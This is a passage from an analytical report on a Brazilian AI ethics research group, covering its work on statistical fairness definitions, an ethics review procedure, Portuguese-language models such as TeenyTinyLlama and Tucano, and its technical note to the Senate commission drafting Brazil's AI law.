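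For developers, the most useful tools are probably the statistical definitions of fairness. One requires hiding sensitive attributes such as race from the model, but in a segregated city a bank's model could still infer race from postcodes. Predictive parity requires the model's positive decisions to be right equally often for each group. Equalised odds requires each group to have the same approval rate among people who would repay a loan, and the same approval rate among those who would not.

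Corrêa stresses that a model generally cannot satisfy all such definitions at once. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, but only 40 of 100 in another. A model satisfies equalised odds if, in both groups, it approves 75% of those who would repay and 25% of those who would not. In the first group it approves 60 applicants who would repay and 5 who would not, so 92% of its approvals are correct. In the second it approves 30 who would repay and 15 who would not, so only 67% are correct. Because these percentages differ, the model fails predictive parity. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and Corrêa thinks the answer depends on context.

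The guide explicitly leaves out reward hacking, corrigibility and risks from advanced AI systems. Corrêa thought it quite possible that problems such as reward hacking would soon reach real products. Leaving these topics out was reasonable for a beginner's guide to the systems of 2021, but it means the guide covers little of what researchers usually call alignment.

### Ethical problem-solving

*Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) proposes an outside check on developers' work, which a guide leaves them to judge for themselves. The procedure draws on the philosophy of Rahel Jaeggi, a critical theorist who thinks that social norms develop as people try to solve problems and find out whether the solutions work. Corrêa and his colleagues call this "dynamic normativity", also the title of Corrêa's thesis. De Oliveira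 is the last of eight authors, and the statement of contributions describes him as "project coordinator". It credits Corrêa and James William Santos with developing the method and writing the article.

The authors illustrate the procedure with an unspecified AI product from a Brazilian organisation. Suppose the product is a model that helps a bank decide on loans:

1. The bank fills in a short pre-assessment to find out which surveys it needs. A loan model uses personal data and affects consumers, so it would probably need the surveys on privacy, discrimination and consumer rights. It could skip the one on children.
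2. The bank completes those surveys, which draw on existing Brazilian law. Each question bears on at least three principles. An answer can add up to one point to the model's impact on a principle, leave it unchanged, or subtract up to one point if the bank has taken precautions. Dividing the total by the maximum gives a score, so 6 points out of a possible 10 for privacy would be 0.6.
3. The bank also answers a more open questionnaire about the model's purpose, its intended users and its possible misuse. Every product goes through this step.
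4. An independent ethics board reads the results and rates the model's impact as low, intermediate or high on six principles: fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability, truthfulness and sustainability. The scores inform the board but do not decide the ratings.
5. The board sends back a recommendation for each principle. If it rated the impact on fairness as high, the bank would learn why fairness matters, what it should do at that level of impact, and how to do it, with worked code for measuring fairness.

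The last step is the real improvement on a list of principles, because many developers would not know how to measure fairness even if they wanted to. The choice of six principles is a bit surprising, because it includes truthfulness and sustainability, which were among the least common in the guideline review, while accountability, which was in the top five, is missing from the board's ratings. The team evidently had to use its own judgement rather than rely only on how many organisations endorse each principle.

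The authors also acknowledge that turning legal duties into points is somewhat arbitrary, and that they deliberately made it easier to raise a score than to lower it. They warn that a weak or compliant board could turn the service into what they call "Ethics Washing as a Service". They also think companies may not use such a procedure unless the law requires it, which fits the argument of the 2022 paper.

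The biggest gap is the lack of evidence that the procedure works. In 2024 the platform existed only as a simple demonstration, and full testing in Brazil was still a plan. Corrêa and de Oliveira had criticised codes of ethics because an experiment found no effect on developers' decisions, but their own procedure had not yet been tested in a similar way.

### The Portuguese language models

The language models address a different inequality. Most large models learn mainly from English text and often work less well in other languages. Corrêa had already made Portuguese versions of the Aira chatbots by retraining existing models. The next step was to train a model from scratch on Portuguese text.

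| Family | First released | Parameters | Portuguese text | De Oliveira an author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeenyTinyLlama | January 2024 | 160 and 460 million | 6.2 billion tokens | Yes |
| Tucano | November 2024 | up to 2.4 billion | 200 billion tokens | No |
| Tucano 2 | March 2026 | 0.5 to 3.7 billion | about 320 billion tokens, plus 9.3 billion synthetic | No |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

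For *TeenyTinyLlama* (2024), Corrêa, Falk and colleagues had a budget of 500 US dollars and a single graphics processor, which determined the size of their models. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 9 billion for the larger model. They had only 6.2 billion, so they reused some of the text, which earlier research suggested does little harm up to about four passes. They also built a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, for Portuguese. It split a 7,400-word sample into 9,937 tokens, about a third fewer than the tokeniser of Meta's Llama produced.

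Three of the five authors were at Bonn, Corrêa listed both universities, and de Oliveira, named last, had no Bonn affiliation. RAIES funded the research, so the paper was the clearest joint product of the Porto Alegre network and Corrêa's new colleagues in Germany. The team released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and reuse them, including commercially.

Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2024) did the work for *Tucano* at Bonn. They assembled a corpus more than 30 times larger and trained models on it for up to about 500 billion tokens, going through the text more than twice. They report that the models matched or beat Portuguese and multilingual models of similar size on several tests. They also found that scores on many Portuguese tests barely correlated with the amount of training, so a good score on one of those tests is weak evidence of a model's quality.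 The project page, *Tucano*, lists the same Apache 2.0 licence.

*PoETa v2* (2025), an outside survey, describes the Tucano models as the largest Portuguese-only models yet trained from scratch. This is doubtful if it refers to parameter count, because the same survey lists Glória, a European Portuguese family with up to 2.7 billion parameters. It may be true of the amount of training.

Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *Tucano 2 Cool* that the first TeenyTinyLlama models had beaten a multilingual model almost four times the size of the larger TeenyTinyLlama, but that keeping up with newer systems such as Alibaba's Qwen3 had become increasingly difficult. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, over 100 times as much text as the new Portuguese corpus contains.

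The Bonn team trained one 0.6-billion-parameter Tucano 2 model from scratch, but the names of the other sizes, such as "Tucano2-qwen-3.7B", indicate that they were adapted from Qwen models. Adapting existing models was probably the practical choice, though it gives up part of the original case for Portuguese-only training. The team had warned in the first Tucano paper that when developers adapt someone else's model, it is hard to tell how much of the performance comes from their own work.

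Tucano 2's developers report that it beats similarly sized multilingual models on several Portuguese tests, using an evaluation suite that they extended. The family includes versions for following instructions and for step-by-step reasoning. According to the University of Bonn, the project had a budget of €10,000, though that may not include computing time.

Tucano 2 is very small next to the leading open models of 2026, some of which have around a trillion parameters, and the team warns against using it for high-stakes work without further safeguards. Its main advantage is openness. Corrêa and colleagues released their data, training recipes and code, so other researchers can check or adapt the work. Amadeus-Verbo, a rival Brazilian family, goes up to 72 billion parameters, but its developers have not disclosed what Portuguese text they used. The Bonn project, Polyglot, has also published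 small models for Hindi and Bengali. The code repository for TeenyTinyLlama is now archived, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*.

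## Has the group influenced AI ethics and law in Brazil?

The group took part in Brazil's debate on AI law, but there is little evidence that it changed the result. Its main attempt to influence the law was its June 2022 technical note to the Senate's commission of jurists. The commission reprinted parts of the note, and several of its proposals resemble articles in the commission's draft law. But other organisations had asked for much the same things, and the commission left out most of the more unusual proposals. The group's academic influence is also hard to measure, because most of the evidence comes from events and courses that de Oliveira ran himself.

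### The three bills

In early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills to consider. The most detailed was bill 21/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had passed in September 2021. It listed principles such as transparency and non-discrimination but created few specific duties. Regulators were to write special rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary". Outside consumer cases and public services, people harmed by an AI system would usually have to prove that a person or company was at fault.

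The other two bills began in the Senate and were much shorter. Bill 5051/2019 would have limited AI to assisting human decisions. It would also have made a system's "supervisor" liable for any harm, without defining that term. Bill 872/2021 would have required AI systems to respect people's autonomy, allow human intervention and make traceable decisions.

In February 2022 the Senate appointed 18 jurists to draft a replacement for all three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. It heard more than 50 speakers in April and May and took written contributions, according to its final report (Senado Federal, *Relatório Final*, 2022).

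### What the technical note proposed

Corrêa emailed the note to the commission on 10 June 2022, with a covering letter in the names of himself, de Oliveira and Ingo Sarlet, the coordinator of the law graduate programme. The note lists 24 people but not what each contributed. De Oliveira's name on the letter shows that he supported the note, but not that he wrote any particular part of it.

Sarlet and colleagues reviewed the bills article by article, concentrating on bill 21/2020, and suggested new wording. They thought the bills did not adequately address stages such as data collection, testing and monitoring, where bias can also enter. They wanted the law to cover a system's whole life cycle and to apply clearly to private companies as well as public bodies.

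They also wanted a wider definition of AI. Bill 21/2020 excluded automation that follows preset rules and cannot learn from its surroundings. That would have left out many industrial robots, Deep Blue (the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997), and possibly some combat drones. Sarlet and colleagues proposed to cover any computer-based system that can process data and pursue goals by interacting with its environment, a definition so broad that it might include a digital thermostat. They also recommended the definition in the European Union's draft AI Act as a possible model.

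They accepted that fault-based liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but the victim of a secret or opaque system may be unable to prove negligence. If trade secrets or opacity made it impossible to assess fault, they wanted those responsible to be liable regardless of fault, unless a more specific law applied.

They made several other requests:

- mandatory impact assessments, including for government systems
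- a dedicated public agency for AI
- two years for companies to prepare before the law took effect, instead of the 90 days in bill 21/2020
- bans on social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour), mass surveillance and autonomous weapons

The list of bans went further, and parts of it would have been very hard to enforce. It included profiling individuals, which could cover an ordinary credit check. It also included any system that creates obstacles to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and a company could hardly know in advance whether its product would do so.

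Sarlet and colleagues' most surprising proposal was to remove a safeguard from Bill 21/2020, the requirement for a public consultation before the government adopted rules that affect AI. They called such consultations democratic but unworkable, because AI changes so quickly. They would have replaced the requirement with a general statement that government use of AI should serve the public interest. This fits badly with their closing argument that wide participation by academics and civil society gives a law more authority.

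### How the commission's draft compares

The commission submitted its draft law in December 2022. On four subjects, it moved away from bill 21/2020 in roughly the direction that the note had proposed:

| Subject | Bill 21/2020 | Technical note | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | Development and application | Whole life cycle | Development, implementation and use, with governance duties from design to retirement |
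| Systems that do not learn | Mostly excluded | Included | Included if they use logic or stored knowledge to work out how to reach a goal |
| Liability | Usually requires fault | No fault needed where secrecy or opacity hides it | No fault needed for high-risk systems, and fault presumed for the rest |
| Impact assessments | None for individual systems | Mandatory, including for government | Mandatory for high-risk systems, with public conclusions |

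The match on life cycles is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Bill 21/2020 already used the phrase "life cycle" in its safety principle, so the commission could have found it without the note. Another academic contributor had asked the jurists to cover the "development, deployment and use" of AI, which is closer to the wording of the draft's first article.

The definitions of AI also differ. Under the draft, an AI system has to infer how to achieve its objectives. A chess program that searches through possible moves would probably qualify, but a factory robot that repeats a fixed sequence might not. Sarlet and colleagues had wanted to include both.

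The difference over liability matters more in practice. Suppose a company rejects a job applicant using a simple scoring system that anyone can inspect. Under the draft, the company would be liable for unlawful harm without proof of fault, because recruitment is on the high-risk list. Under the note's rule, the applicant would normally have to prove fault, because the system is open to inspection. If the company used an opaque system that is not high-risk, such as one that plans a warehouse's deliveries, the note's rule could make it liable without fault, while under the draft it could still try to show that it had been careful.

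The commission of jurists covered impact assessments in far more detail than Sarlet and colleagues, who had written one paragraph on them. The commission wrote five articles on who should carry out an assessment, what it should cover and how the public could take part in updating it. It also proposed a public database of assessments for high-risk systems.

The note's other requests had less success. The jurists' draft banned social scoring only by public authorities, and only where it was "illegitimate or disproportionate". Instead of banning live facial recognition by the police, the draft would have allowed it for certain purposes, such as finding missing people, if Congress passed a specific law and a judge gave permission. It did not ban autonomous weapons. It required the government to designate an authority for AI, but not to create a new agency, and it allowed one year of preparation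 rather than two. The jurists kept public consultation, and added public hearings, for rules that the AI authority issued.

### Did the note influence the draft?

The commission received the note. Senado Federal lists it as number 75 of 103 written contributions, some of them duplicates, and reprints its proposed wording across seven pages of an annex. Somebody must have read it closely enough to choose the extracts, but this does not show that the jurists adopted anything because of it. PUCRS could also have reached the jurists through Gabrielle Sarlet, one of the professors named in the note, who spoke at a hearing on the principles of AI regulation before Corrêa sent the note.

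Similar wording is weak evidence of influence because many people were drawing on the same ideas. Sarlet and colleagues explicitly endorsed the recommendations that LAPIN, a Brazilian laboratory for internet policy, had made in September 2021 on bill 21/2020. LAPIN sent the commission its own contribution, and one of its founding members spoke at a hearing. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, also warned the jurists of "serious risks" in the bill's fault-based liability rule. The jurists cited American and European regulation to explain their emphasis on impact assessments.

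An unusual idea that appeared in the note and then in the draft would be better evidence of influence. The best candidate is the link between opacity and liability. The draft allows the AI authority to add systems to the high-risk list on several grounds, including that they are hard to explain or audit. Their providers would then be liable without fault. The note's proposal has a similar effect, but it relies on a court finding that secrecy had concealed fault, while the draft relies on the regulator's list. The jurists could easily have reached this idea on their own, since opacity is a common concern in AI policy.

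The note probably helped a little to support positions that already had backing. Showing that it had more influence would require evidence such as an internal draft or testimony from a commission member.

### What happened to the bill

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the jurists' draft as bill 2338/2023. A speaker in a Senate transcript describes the bill as the result of the jurists' work. The bill therefore brought to Congress the draft's approach to life cycles, definitions, liability and impact assessments.

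The Senate then created a temporary committee in August 2023 to examine this bill and related ones, according to a report by the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. The committee approved a revised text on 5 December 2024. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reported that Gomes had removed some passages to secure a deal between the government and the opposition. Senators had been arguing over whether the law should require AI systems to help combat disinformation. In 2022, Sarlet and colleagues had supported a related measure, a ban on using AI to spread fake news.

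The bill later moved to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation that analysed the sessions. It is unclear whether the Chamber had voted on the bill by late 2026. The bill has gone through several rounds of amendments since the 2022 draft, which makes the note's influence even harder to trace.

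### The case for a Global South voice

Sarlet and colleagues argued that Brazil has very different needs from the countries "ahead" in the technology race, and that its law should reflect them. They wanted one of the law's objectives to be reducing social and regional inequality. They also warned that AI could replace much of the work Brazilians do and might cause an economic collapse, so they said the government should plan new jobs and training for displaced workers.

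This is the practical side of the group's earlier complaint that rich countries write most AI ethics guidelines. The argument is fairly persuasive, because people who write rules tend to start with the problems they know. A European legislator has less reason to think about wrongful arrests in Rio de Janeiro or the future of Brazil's informal workers.

The note also shows how hard it is to act on this argument. Its signatories recommended a European definition of AI and said that the aims of the EU's draft law should guide Brazil's. They objected to bill 21/2020's vague references to global good practice, and reasonably pointed out that China, the United States and the EU govern AI in very different ways. But they suggested the OECD and two professional associations, ACM and IEEE, as possible models, and all three are based in France or the United States. They added that Brazil could develop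 its own practices instead.

Such borrowing can be sensible, since a country does not need its own definition of everything and similar rules make it easier for companies to work across borders. But it suggests that the group's case is mainly about priorities, because Brazil could use European legal tools and still decide for itself which harms matter most.

The commission held a similar view. Its jurists wrote that their proposal should not be a "legal transplant" of foreign rules, a point they credited to experts at an international seminar in June 2022. They also treated racism as central to the risks of AI in Brazil. Others were therefore making the same case as the group, and there is no good reason to think the group persuaded them.

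Published criticism of the group's position is hard to find. One fairly obvious objection is that researchers at a private university in the comparatively rich south of Brazil cannot speak for all of Brazil, let alone the whole Global South. The group had admitted a similar weakness in its own guideline review.

### Teaching and events

De Oliveira's colloquium in April 2024 was the group's most ambitious academic event. It was scheduled to run for five days, in person and online, with a free stream on YouTube. Researchers could submit papers in Portuguese, Spanish or English, which made it easier for people elsewhere in Latin America to take part.

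ANPOF's announcement lists 24 "confirmed" keynote speakers, including Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, and Michael Schulz, Corrêa's co-adviser at Bonn. It also lists Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, whom the organisers billed as the creator of "ChatGPT-4". The announcement is a call for papers from before the event, so it does not show who actually spoke.

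The list is also a little awkward for the group's argument about the Global South. About three quarters of the speakers worked in North America or Europe, and none had a listed affiliation with a Brazilian institution. Brazilians may well have given many of the shorter papers, and the organizers may have invited foreign speakers to connect them with local students. Still, the list is better evidence of de Oliveira's contacts abroad than of his influence in Brazil.

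His teaching probably reached fewer people but in more depth. In the second half of 2024 he and Camila Palhares Barbosa taught a 45-hour graduate seminar on AI ethics, open to students with no background in the subject. They taught it in English, partly so students could practise the language. According to the syllabus, they covered algorithmic injustice, feminist criticism and whether robots can be moral agents. They also assigned de Oliveira's article on a decolonial critical theory of AI.

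The syllabus includes nothing by Corrêa, even though one week dealt with how to combine people's preferences, a central topic of his thesis, which de Oliveira had approved only a few months earlier. De Oliveira and Barbosa may have wanted a different approach, since they designed the course around critics of mainstream AI ethics. Because of this omission, the course is evidence of de Oliveira's own influence on students, but not of the influence of the work he supervised.

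De Oliveira has also worked with other students, including Marcelo Pasetti, his co-author on the 2024 article about trust and AI security, so his interest in AI did not depend on Corrêa. However, one joint article is little evidence of how widely their ideas spread.

Citations by Brazilian researchers would be a better measure of academic reach, but no published count seems to separate them from citations abroad. Some of the clearest outside interest is in the Portuguese language models, which other researchers have included in their surveys. However, most of the credit for those models belongs to Corrêa's team at Bonn rather than to the group in Porto Alegre.
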